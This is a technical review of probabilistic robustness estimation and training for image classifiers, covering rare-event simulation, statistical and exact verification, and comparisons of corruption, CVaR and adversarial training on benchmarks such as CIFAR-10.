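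A violation probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷ is the product of six factors of 0.1 and one of 0.3, so splitting takes seven rounds. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, these need about 70 million runs of the network. If the moves produced fully independent samples, the relative error would be about 7.5%. Plain sampling would need about 330 million runs for a relative error of 10%, so the reduction in runs is useful but not dramatic. For a probability of 10⁻¹², splitting needs about 120 million runs and plain sampling needs 10¹⁴. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/p for splitting and with 1/p for plain sampling.

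### Tests against known answers

Webb and colleagues first tried the method on a small network that could be verified exactly. The network takes six inputs describing the paths of two cars and predicts whether the cars will collide. The dataset comes with 500 properties to check. Exact methods had shown that 172 of them can be violated and 328 cannot.

Splitting found a violation for all 172 properties that had one. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ samples missed the eight rarest and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for a typical splitting run. For the more common violations, where plain sampling is reliable, the two estimates agreed closely. Both methods returned zero for the other 328 properties, as any sampler would, because those properties have no violations.

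Finding no violation in 10¹⁰ samples correctly put an upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ on each of those eight probabilities, but treating them as zero was wrong.

Setting ρ to 0.5 gave slightly biased estimates for rare violations, and 0.1 worked better. Varying the number of samples between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference, but the number of moves per round mattered a great deal for images. On MNIST, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many dimensions and needed more moves, up to 2,000 in the tests. With too few moves, the estimates for the rarest CIFAR-10 errors were too high by several powers of ten.

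The method also ran on the two-million-parameter network, a DenseNet that sorts photographs into 100 classes. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes. Memory limited Webb and colleagues to 300 samples at a time. The estimates matched those from plain sampling wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to work.

### What a certificate could not show during training

In another experiment, Webb and colleagues followed an MNIST network while it trained for robustness. They trained it normally for 100 passes through the data, then for another 100 with a method that Wong and Kolter published in 2018. That method encloses every output that the allowed changes could produce in a larger, simpler region, and trains on the worst point of that region. The training size grew from 0.01 to 0.1 per pixel over the first 50 passes. At intervals, Webb and colleagues estimated the violation probability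 of 50 test images at three sizes:

- At 0.1, the network was already robust on most images before the robust training began.
- At 0.2, the violation probabilities fell as training went on, although the network never trained on changes of that size.
- At 0.3, robustness began to fall after about 20 passes, well before the training size had reached 0.1.

Training against small changes therefore helped against somewhat larger ones but hurt against even larger ones. The test used one small network and 50 images, so the drop at 0.3 may not occur elsewhere.

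Wong and Kolter's method also certifies an image as robust if even the worst point of the enclosing region gives the correct class. An image that fails this test may still be robust, because the worst point may be one that no allowed change can produce. The certified share is therefore a lower bound on the share of robust images.

Simulation gives an upper limit on the share of images that are robust. A robust image always produces an estimate of zero, so the share of images with a zero estimate can't be lower than the robust share. The true share lies between the two limits.

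However, the certificates were available for only part of the experiment. The calculation ran out of graphics memory at 0.1 before the 32nd pass and at 0.2 and 0.3 throughout, so it could not have revealed the decline at 0.3. More memory might not have helped, because a missing certificate does not distinguish a violation probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ from one of 10⁻².

### Testing against a threshold instead of estimating

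A manufacturer may only need to know whether the violation probability is below some acceptable level p_c. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2021) addressed this question in *Scalable Quantitative Verification for Deep Neural Networks*. According to *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021), that method uses plain sampling, so the number of runs is proportional to 1/p_c. At 95% confidence, a threshold of 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples with no violations, while a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ would take about 3 × 10¹⁵, which is infeasible. However, plain samples are independent by construction, so the confidence level holds for any network.

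Tit and colleagues tested much smaller thresholds with a variant of splitting called the Last Particle simulation. It keeps a small set of N samples. At each step, it deletes the sample with the lowest score and makes that score the new level. It then replaces the deleted sample with a copy of another one, which it moves around while keeping its score above the new level. If the replacements are independent draws, each step lowers the natural logarithm of the remaining probability by 1/N on average.

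The test passes the network at an input if the simulation runs m steps without reaching an error. Tit and colleagues choose m so that, if the violation probability is above p_c, the chance of wrongly passing the network is at most α. With two samples, p_c = 10⁻³⁰ and α = 1%, the simulation needs 138 steps on average to reach p_c, and 167 steps are enough for the guarantee. Each step takes a few dozen runs of the network.

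They calculate that this takes about one ten-thousandth of the computation of Webb and colleagues' method at typical settings. Part of the saving comes from needing only a rough estimate to compare with a threshold. With only two samples, the estimate of a probability of 10⁻⁶ is typically wrong by a factor of up to about 40, while the earlier method's 10,000 samples could get within a few per cent. A factor of 40 hardly matters when the threshold is 10⁻³⁰, but it would matter when comparing two networks.

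On MNIST, Tit and colleagues compared their test with DeepPoly, a method that proves robustness for some images and leaves the rest undecided. They used uniform noise and a threshold of 10⁻³⁵.

| Largest change per pixel | Images proved robust by DeepPoly | Images that pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The test never fails a robust image, so the share of robust images lies between the values in the two columns. At 0.1, these are 63 points apart. The gap includes both robust images that DeepPoly could not prove robust and images with adversarial examples that noise almost never hits. The experiment can't show how many there are of each.

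Tit and colleagues also tested ResNet50, a widely used network for ImageNet photographs, on 100 images that it classified correctly. Under uniform noise of up to 0.02 per pixel, 81% of the images passed at a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵. The test took about 34 seconds and 1,537 runs of the network per image.

### Errors that a simulation never reaches

Any error a simulation finds is real and can be checked, but if it finds none, the conclusion depends on how well the samples explored the space. Splitting uses the score s to guide samples towards errors, and this can fail. Suppose s rises along a broad ridge to just below zero, and also has a narrow spike elsewhere that crosses zero. The first samples are likely to land on the ridge and miss the spike. Each new level then keeps the samples that are highest on the ridge, and small steps can't carry them across the low ground to the spike, so the simulation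 reports a violation probability of zero even though errors exist.

Statisticians say that such a chain of moves mixes poorly. Tit and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds in the limit of many moves, and that convergence is exponentially fast if the moves satisfy a technical condition. The proof doesn't establish how many moves a particular network needs.

One of their experiments suggests that this can go wrong. They tested networks from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, on 225 combinations of network and property, with a threshold of 10⁻⁵⁰. An exact verifier found violations in 112 of these cases, but the simulation passed nine of those 112. It made the same decisions in all ten runs. It also passed every case that the verifier had proved safe, and reached a decision in the six cases where the verifier gave none.

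Tit and colleagues attribute the nine cases to a threshold that was not low enough, which would mean the violation probabilities were below 10⁻⁵⁰. But these networks have only five inputs, so a region that covers just one hundred-millionth of the allowed range in each input has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under uniform noise, ten billion times the threshold. A much smaller region would be hard to represent in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. It seems at least as likely that two samples, with 40 moves per replacement, never reached the errors. If so, repeating the run did not help, because all ten runs failed in the same way.

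For the ImageNet photographs, Tit and colleagues used only 20 moves per replacement. No exact answers exist for those images to show whether 20 were enough, but a gradient-based attack offers a partial check. If the attack finds an adversarial example where the simulation found none, the violation probability is either positive but tiny or large enough that the simulation should have found one. A longer run can help to decide which.

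Later methods try to guide the samples better. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) uses the network's gradients, which give the direction in which the score rises fastest, whereas earlier estimators used only the outputs. *SCARCE* (2026) uses subset simulation, which, like splitting, multiplies conditional probabilities over nested events, but it learns from data how to choose those events. Its intended uses include rare outputs of language models, which have no natural score to guide the sampling. For MNIST errors under perturbation, its mean absolute error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of conventional subset simulation with tuned settings, which systematically overcounted errors. The reference values came from a denser simulation, so this comparison would not reveal errors that both simulations missed.

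Importance sampling instead draws samples from a distribution under which errors are common, then weights each sample to correct for the change in distribution. Webb and colleagues rejected it for images because it scales badly with the number of dimensions. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) applies a new version to a residual network. However, it perturbs the network's weights rather than its inputs and replaces the loss with a linear approximation to save time, so its results are not evidence about noise in images.

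### Proving a limit on the probability

A proof avoids the problem of missed regions because it covers every allowed change at once. Weng and colleagues start from existing worst-case methods, which place a linear function below the margin between the predicted label and one rival:

margin at x′ ≥ A·x′ + d, for every x′ within ε of x

Here A is a list of weights, one per pixel, and d is a constant. Let μ = A·x + d be the lower bound's value at the unchanged image. Because the bound is linear, an attack can lower it by at most ε‖A‖₁, so the rival class cannot get the higher score if μ > ε‖A‖₁.

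For random noise that is independent on each pixel, symmetric and at most ε in size, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sums of independent bounded terms, gives

P(margin ≤ 0) ≤ exp( −μ² / (2ε²‖A‖₂²) )

whenever μ is positive. The Euclidean length ‖A‖₂ has replaced the sum of absolute weights, and for images it is usually much smaller. With 784 equal weights of size a, the sum is 784a and the length is only 28a. If A and μ stayed fixed, a proof that the margin stays positive with probability 99.99% would then cover noise about 6.5 times as large as the worst-case proof.

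The actual gains are far smaller:

| Network | Worst-case proof | Proof for 99.99% of changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 76% |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0240 | 0.0352 | 47% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 11% |

The two middle columns give the largest ε the method could prove, averaged over ten images. The gains are small because the linear function must lie below the margin everywhere in the perturbation set. As ε grows, the function has to drop, and it drops faster for deeper networks. Relaxing the required probability barely helps. For the three-layer MNIST network, lowering it from 99.99% to 5% raises ε only from 0.0352 to 0.0360, so the looseness of the linear function, rather than the required probability, limits the result.

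The extra calculation takes almost no time once the worst-case bound is available, and Weng and colleagues ran it on a laptop. But each bound covers only one rival label. With ten classes there are nine rivals, and adding up their failure probabilities lowers a 99.99% guarantee to 99.91%. The proofs for CIFAR-10 also cover very little noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0021 is about half of one brightness step, while Wang and colleagues used sampling to measure accuracy under noise of about eight steps.

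### What exact verification costs in 2026

Exact verification could handle only small networks in 2019 but has improved a great deal since. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on a common set of problems with comparable hardware. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can prove the property, find a counterexample or fail to decide.

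The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It ran on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. It places linear bounds on the network's outputs, like those that Weng and colleagues use, and where the bounds are too loose to settle the question it splits the problem into smaller cases. Some of its results were:

| Problem set | Size of network | Time limit | Solved |
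|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | 13,000 parameters | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification, 30 inputs | 4,000 parameters | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Photographs in 100 classes, 3,072 inputs | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |

Some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days to solve, and a few never finished. Three tools now solve all of them in under two minutes each, so for networks of that size there is little reason to rely on simulation, which can miss errors. The photograph set leaves out images that a basic method can verify, so the 80% figure understates performance on ordinary test images.

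The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, are so hard that the competition uses versions with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and allows changes of only 1/255 per pixel. The networks that verifiers handle best were often trained in ways that make proofs easier.

Even with that training, verification can be slow. Kaulen trained six networks to be provably robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier failed to decide 2,994 of the 60,000 cases (5%), and these alone used about 35 days of computing time.

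For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier proved 60.28% of images correct and robust to changes of size up to 2/255 and timed out on 14.33%, so the network's adversarial accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. By comparison, testing one random change to each test image would estimate the network-wide violation probability to within about half a percentage point.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If tools give different answers, a valid counterexample shows which is correct, but a false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample.

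Rounding is another difficulty. Many verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, but networks run in finite precision, so a result very close to the boundary can differ between the two. Ladner and colleagues mention machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Simulation runs the network itself, so the errors it finds occur in the program that people will use.

Simulation complements proof because it is most useful on the inputs that a verifier leaves undecided. For the 1,433 images on which the verifier timed out, a tester could run an attack and then splitting. Any error found would settle the worst-case question for that image, and splitting would also estimate how often random changes cause errors. If neither method found an error, the worst-case question would stay open, but the tester would have some evidence that random changes rarely cause errors on that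 image.

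## Experiments comparing training methods under both measures

Training a network against attacks (adversarial training) could make it worse under random noise, because it concentrates on rare, damaging changes and might neglect ordinary ones, but it should also give some protection from noise by pushing errors further from each image. Wang and colleagues found that training on noise gave better results under noise than adversarial training did. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods on seven image datasets and ten network designs, and found that adversarial training gave better results. Most of the disagreement comes from how *PRBench* treats images that a network gets wrong before any noise is added.

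### What each method trains on

Corruption training, the method that Wang and colleagues used, adds a random change to each training image and minimises the average loss:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) and over δ drawn from p of L(θ, x + δ, y)

It takes about as long as ordinary training, but averaging the loss gives little weight to rare errors. If one change in a thousand causes an error with a loss of 5, that error adds only 0.005 to the average.

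Robey and colleagues replaced the average loss over changes to the input with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the mean of the largest losses, with ρ setting the share of losses included. For example, if 20 noisy copies of an image have one loss of 3, one of 1 and eighteen of 0.1, the average is 0.29 and the worst case is 3. With ρ at 10%, CVaR is the mean of the two largest losses, which is 2. CVaR equals the average when ρ is 100% and approaches the worst case as ρ shrinks towards zero.

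A developer can compute CVaR without sorting the losses:

CVaR(ρ) = minimum over α of [ α + (1/ρ) × average of max(L − α, 0) ]

At the best α, only a share ρ of the changes produce a loss greater than α. Because the formula is a minimisation, training can adjust α and the network's parameters together in small gradient steps. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, calls the resulting method a "tractable, risk-aware algorithm".

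An image whose CVaR is below log 2, or about 0.69, has a violation probability below ρ, so it passes the test for ProbAcc(ρ). When a network makes an error, it gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least log 2. If a share ρ or more of the changes caused errors, the worst ρ share of losses would all be at least log 2, and so would their average, which is the CVaR.

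AT-PR, a hybrid method that several of the *PRBench* researchers published in 2025, runs a PGD attack on each image from several random starting points, which usually produces several different adversarial examples. It then estimates how far the region of errors extends around each example and trains on the one with the widest region. Ordinary adversarial training picks the example with the highest loss, which may lie in a region so narrow that noise would almost never reach it. Removing a wide region should reduce the violation probability more than removing a narrow one.

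### Results on correctly classified images

Zhang and colleagues trained 229 networks. The table shows some results for ResNet-18, a network with about 12 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. In training, they limited the change to each pixel value to 8/255, or about 0.03. The survival rate is the share of random changes that leave the answer correct, averaged over the test images that the network classifies correctly without noise. They estimated it from 100 uniform random changes per image.

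| Training method | Accuracy on unchanged images | Survival rate, noise of 0.03 | Survival rate, noise of 0.12 | Adversarial accuracy (AutoAttack) | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Corruption, uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 0.0% | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 44.01% | 160 |
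| Adversarial, PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% | 30 |
| Adversarial, KL-PGD | 87.55% | 99.63% | 94.72% | 44.77% | 27 |

Zhang and colleagues added a variant called KL-PGD. It searches for the change to an image that moves the network's output probabilities furthest from those on the unchanged image, rather than the change that raises the loss most, and then trains on the changed image in the usual way.

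By these figures, optimising the worst case also improves robustness to noise. PGD training reduces the errors from noise at 0.03 from 2.36% to 0.37%, while corruption training reduces them only to 0.88%. Corruption training also leaves adversarial accuracy at zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free".

In this comparison, CVaR training has a lower survival rate than corruption training at both sizes, is four points less accurate on unchanged images, and takes twenty times as long. However, the benchmark used only 20 noisy copies per image, so any ρ below 5% still depends on the single worst copy.

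The CVaR network also shows that a weak attack can badly overestimate adversarial accuracy. The network correctly classified 33.45% of the test images under a 20-step PGD attack, but none under an attack devised by Carlini and Wagner.

### Counting all the images

The survival rate covers only the images that each network classifies correctly, which are 83.83% of images for the PGD-trained network and 94.17% for the noise-trained network. The images that only the noise-trained network classifies correctly are probably harder than average and more easily misclassified when noise is added, so they likely lower its survival rate.

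For example, a network that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" would have a survival rate of 100% at every noise level, higher than any network in the benchmark, because noise never changes its output.

Zhang and colleagues exclude misclassified images because they do not regard a stable wrong answer as robustness. In support they cite a paper by Li, Chen and Ho from 2024, which holds that a misclassified image should have a robustness of zero. But giving an image a score of zero is not the same as leaving it out. If misclassified images score zero, the average over all images is

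accuracy on unchanged images × survival rate

The benchmark already follows this rule for adversarial accuracy, where misclassified images count as failures.

The next table gives this product for seven networks, calculated from the benchmark's figures. The benchmark does not report the product itself. These values slightly understate accuracy on noisy images because they omit images that a network gets wrong without noise but right with it.

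| Training method | Noise of 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Corruption, uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Corruption, Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 82.4% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial, KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

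At a noise size of 0.03, the size used in training, corruption training with uniform noise beats PGD training by almost ten points, and even ordinary training beats it by nine. PGD training makes correct answers more stable, but for a user who counts every wrong answer, that adds only about two points at this noise level, while lower accuracy on unchanged images subtracts eleven.

Uniform-noise training does better than PGD training at 0.08, but PGD training does better at 0.10. The omitted images can't explain PGD training's lead at 0.12. The noise-trained network misclassifies only 5.83% of unchanged images, and even if noise corrected all of those mistakes, its accuracy would be 72.2%, compared with 79.5% for PGD training. At 0.10 the gap is only 3.5 points, so the omitted images could change the ranking, but only if noise corrected more than half of the noise-trained network's mistakes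 on unchanged images.

Probabilistic accuracy changes in the same way. With a tolerance of 1% and noise of 0.03, 98.01% of the PGD-trained network's correctly classified images pass, compared with 94.90% for uniform-noise training. Over all images, 82.2% and 89.4% pass, respectively. The last two figures should be close to exact, because a misclassified image can pass only if at least 99% of the random changes correct it.

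The survival rate still separates the effect of noise from mistakes the network makes anyway, and it is a fair way to compare one network at several noise levels. To compare two networks with different accuracies, a tester could compute the survival rate on the images that both networks classify correctly.

### Noise stronger than in training

When all images are counted, the benchmark's results match those of Wang and colleagues. Their noise-trained network also did better than adversarial training at the size used in training and worse at about 0.10. But another network, which they trained on noise of about 0.10, did better than adversarial training at that size too.

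The reversal in the benchmark therefore seems to depend on testing a network with more noise than it saw in training. Zhang and colleagues kept the training perturbations at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and tested with noise up to almost four times as large. Adversarially trained networks performed much better under this larger noise. A plausible reason is that a small worst-case change moves an image much further towards the decision boundary than a random change of the same size, so training a network to resist small attacks also protects it against much larger random noise.

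The results for the network trained on Gaussian noise support this explanation. It stays ahead of PGD training up to 0.10 and is level with it at 0.12. Gaussian noise seems to be stronger than uniform noise at the same nominal setting, since the ordinary network's survival rate at 0.08 is 61.88% under Gaussian noise and 76.19% under uniform noise. Training on Gaussian noise was therefore much like training on a larger amount of uniform noise, and it lowered accuracy on unchanged images by less than one further point. AT-PR and KL-PGD still do about three points better at 0.12.

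Adversarial training does not always tolerate stronger noise than noise training does. On MNIST, where the training size was 0.3, noise training does better at large sizes even by the benchmark's own measure. Under uniform noise of size 0.45, the survival rate is 99.43% for a network trained on Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, and 97.78% for one trained with PGD. Under Gaussian noise of the same nominal size, the rates are 99.52% and 90.42%.

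### Generalisation gaps in the benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each score drops from training images to test images. The table gives the drops in percentage points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) is adversarial training with a penalty on differences between the network's outputs for an image and its attacked version.

| Training method | Gap under a PGD attack | Gap under noise of 0.03 |
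|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Corruption, uniform noise | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| CVaR | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| ALP | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial, KL-PGD | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 25.0 | 11.4 |
| AT-PR | 27.4 | 11.7 |

For every adversarially trained network here, the gap is smaller under noise than under attack, which fits what Wang and colleagues found. The difference between the two gaps can be wider in a larger network. PGD training on CIFAR-10 gave ViT-Large, a vision transformer with 307 million parameters, a gap of 51.6 points under attack and 10.9 under noise.

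The noise gaps can't be gaps in the survival rate, because the PGD-trained network's survival rate on test images is 99.63%, and adding its 11.4-point gap would put the rate on training images at 111%. If the calculation includes misclassified images, the gaps make sense, and the network would classify about 95% of noisy training images and 83.5% of noisy test images correctly. Much of the benchmark's reported robustness gap is therefore probably ordinary overfitting, which would exist even without noise.

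Zhang and colleagues write that noise-based methods consistently have smaller gaps than adversarial training. That holds for the table above, but not for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where the gap under noise of 0.03 is 24.8 points for corruption training and 3.7 for ALP. ALP's gap is small partly because its network classifies only 43.68% of unchanged test images correctly, compared with 74.93% for corruption training.

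They explain the gaps with an analysis of stability. A training method is stable if replacing one training image hardly changes the trained network's loss on any input. A stable method can't depend much on the particular images in the training set, so its gap must be small. For adversarial training with n images and T training steps, their bound is

gap ≤ 1/n + (2a² + n·a·b)T / ( s(n − 1) )

Here a limits how fast the loss can change as the network's parameters change, and s limits how fast the gradient can change. The extra term b allows for sudden jumps in the gradient, which occur because a tiny adjustment to the parameters can switch which change to the image is worst. For large n the bound is close to abT/s, which doesn't shrink as the developer adds images. Without b, the bound would shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n.

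If the underlying loss has no such jumps, neither does its average over random noise, so the analysis favours corruption training. But like the bounds Wang and colleagues used, it compares upper limits rather than actual gaps. The limit for adversarial training is also loose, because b stays above zero even when the allowed change is zero, which makes adversarial training the same as ordinary training.

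Zhang and colleagues extend the result to CVaR, claiming that its objective is smooth whenever the underlying loss is. A simple example contradicts this. Take a network with one parameter θ between −1 and 1, a loss of 1 + θδ, and δ drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For each δ the loss is a straight line in θ, which is perfectly smooth. The mean of the worst ρ share of losses is

CVaR(ρ) = 1 + (1 − ρ)|θ|

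which has a kink at θ = 0 for every ρ below 100%. The gradient jumps there, just as it does in adversarial training, so the claim needs some further condition. The small gaps measured for CVaR training are evidence in their own right, but this analysis doesn't explain them.

The researchers also prove a version of the bound for methods such as ALP, and they attribute PGD training's large gap under attack to its lack of a penalty term. However, KL-PGD uses the same training loss as PGD, also without a penalty term, and its gap under attack is ten points smaller. The two methods differ only in how they search for adversarial examples.

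### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

A newer method derives its training objective from a bound on the violation probability. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, define two probability distributions over images. The distance distribution p_dis is Gaussian noise around the original image. The victim distribution p_vic gives more probability to images on which the network has a higher loss:

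p_vic(x′) = exp( c₂ L(x′) ) / Z

where c₂ is a positive constant and Z makes the total probability 1. Adversarial examples are images to which both distributions give a fairly high probability, so the idea is to train the network in a way that pushes the two apart. Their theorem puts a lower limit on the probability of a correct answer under noise:

1 − v(x) ≥ 1 − [ log Z − H(p_dis) − KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) ] / γ*

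H is the entropy of the noise distribution, a measure of its spread, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The factor γ* is the smallest value of c₂L among all images the network misclassifies, whether or not they are near the original.

The expression in square brackets simplifies to c₂ times the average loss under noise, so the theorem is equivalent to

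v(x) ≤ c₂ × (average loss under noise) / γ*

This is a case of Markov's inequality. If every error has a loss of at least t, and errors occur with probability v, then errors contribute at least v × t to the average loss.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir treat γ* as a positive scaling factor and conclude that raising KL − log Z raises the lower bound. But γ* depends on the network's parameters, so it changes during training. An update that reduces the average loss by 10% could reduce γ* by 20%, which would weaken the bound. The proof is valid for any fixed network, but it doesn't show that every improvement in the training objective improves the bound.

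This flaw is easy to repair. As the discussion of CVaR showed, the cross-entropy loss is at least log 2 whenever the network errs, so γ* is never below c₂ log 2. Putting that value into the bound gives

v(x) ≤ (average loss under noise) / 0.69

which contains nothing that depends on the parameters except the average loss. An average loss of 0.07 guarantees a violation probability of at most about 10%. Once the average loss reaches 0.69, the bound is useless.

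The simplified form also shows that the way to improve this bound is to minimise the average loss under Gaussian noise, which is corruption training. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove a closely related result, that with enough samples per image, the gradient in the idealised version of their method converges to the gradient of the noise-averaged loss.

The version that Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir use in practice is much closer to adversarial training. For each training image, it starts from a random image and takes 100 steps, each adding a little noise and then moving towards the original image and towards higher loss. The idealised method would correct for this preference for high losses by weighting each sample in proportion to exp(−c₂L), with c₂ = 0.42. But the practical version draws only one sample per image, so such steep weights would almost entirely remove the hard images from training.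 They therefore replace c₂ in the weights with a constant β = 0.001. This nearly eliminates the correction, since a sample with a loss of 10 has a weight only 1% below that of a sample with zero loss.

They prove that, with large batches, the practical version minimises a different quantity for each image:

(1/λ) log( average of exp(λL) under noise ), with λ = c₂ − β

It also gives vulnerable images slightly less weight. This quantity, called the entropic risk, lies between the average loss and the worst loss. Since it is never below the average, it also gives an upper limit on the violation probability, but a looser one.

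They compared the method with six kinds of adversarial training, AT-PR and ordinary training. These are some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where clean logit pairing (CLP) is a relative of ALP that applies its main loss to unchanged images:

| Training method | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under a PGD attack | Correct under noise of 0.1 | Correct under noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
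| Adversarial, PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| CLP | 83.23% | 44.11% | 95.37% | 78.77% |
| AT-PR | 80.33% | 40.58% | 95.25% | 78.22% |
| Probabilistic Adversarial Training | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

The new method had the highest score under noise for both networks tested, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at all four noise levels. Its lead over the next best method was 0.1 to 0.3 points at noise level 0.1 and 0.3 to 3.5 points at noise level 0.2. In the table above, its accuracy under attack is 13 points lower than that of PGD training.

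The scores under noise are higher than the accuracy on unchanged images, so they too must leave out misclassified images. Multiplying them by accuracy changes the ranking at 0.1, where CLP then scores higher than the new method for both networks on both datasets. With the table's figures, for example, CLP gets 79.4% and the new method 78.8%. At 0.2, the new method still scores higher in all four cases.

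Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir did not test CVaR training or corruption training, although their own bound supports using the latter. Their results show that the new method improves on adversarial training under strong noise, but not whether it improves on training with strong noise directly, which would be the most informative comparison.

The paper's evidence for the weights is also weak. With a larger residual network on CIFAR-100, removing the weights reduced the score at 0.2 from 67.12% to 63.98%, a surprisingly large effect for weights that are so nearly equal. Adding weights to training with the fast gradient sign method raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 0.00% to 42.63% for the larger network on CIFAR-10, but accuracy stayed close to zero in the other three cases. Differences this erratic could easily arise by chance between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

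### Whether noise needs its own training methods

Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest from their benchmark results that there may be "limited practical need" for separate methods that target probabilistic robustness, because strong adversarial training already improves it so much. They call this a bold hypothesis and add that it is still difficult to balance robustness, generalisation and accuracy on unchanged images with adversarial training.

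The hypothesis is most convincing for a developer who faces attacks as well as noise, or who can't predict how strong the noise will be. On CIFAR-10, PGD training loses only four points of accuracy as the noise grows from 0.03 to 0.12, while uniform-noise training loses 27. KL-PGD is a better choice for noise than PGD training because it is more accurate at all four noise levels and takes slightly less time, though its adversarial accuracy is less than two points lower.

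The argument for adversarial training is much less convincing if noise is the only concern and its strength is roughly known, because corruption training then gives a more accurate network in a tenth of the time. Adversarial training overtakes corruption training when the noise is stronger, and the same calculation for three other cases shows that how much stronger depends on the network and the dataset. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

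| Network and dataset | Corruption, noise of 0.03 | PGD, noise of 0.03 | Corruption, noise of 0.12 | PGD, noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 72.7% | 57.6% | 30.4% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 64.0% | 49.8% | 48.7% | 46.4% |
| ViT-Large, CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 85.6% |

On CIFAR-100, adversarial training is already ahead at a noise level of 0.08. On TinyImageNet and with ViT-Large, it never catches up within the range tested. The benchmark includes five vision transformers, all pretrained on other data, and four of them do better with corruption training than with PGD training at every noise level. For ViT-Large, even ordinary training without noise beats PGD training at a noise level of 0.12, by 86.7% to 85.6%.

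## Random noise, deliberate attack and the choice of distribution

Training against small attacks can protect a network from much larger random noise, because most of a random change doesn't bring the image closer to an error. For a flat decision boundary, this effect can be written as a formula, which also shows that the violation probability at a single input can be low even when the minimal adversarial distance is much smaller than the typical size of the noise.

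### How often noise crosses a flat boundary

Suppose the decision boundary near an input is flat, lies at distance r and has only errors beyond it. An attacker can go straight to the boundary, so the minimal adversarial distance is r. Noise causes an error only if the part of it that points straight at the boundary is longer than r. If every pixel value gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, that part is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. So

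v(x) = Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

Noise with standard deviation σ in each of n pixel values has a typical length of σ√n, which is about 55σ for a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072). If this length equals r, the length of the shortest successful attack, then σ = r/√3072 and the boundary is 55.4 standard deviations away. The first row of the table gives the violation probability in that case.

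| Typical length of the noise | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| Same as the shortest attack | 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ |
| 5 times as long | 7 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 10 times as long | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 20 times as long | 0.3% |
| 24 times as long | 1% |
| 50 times as long | 13% |

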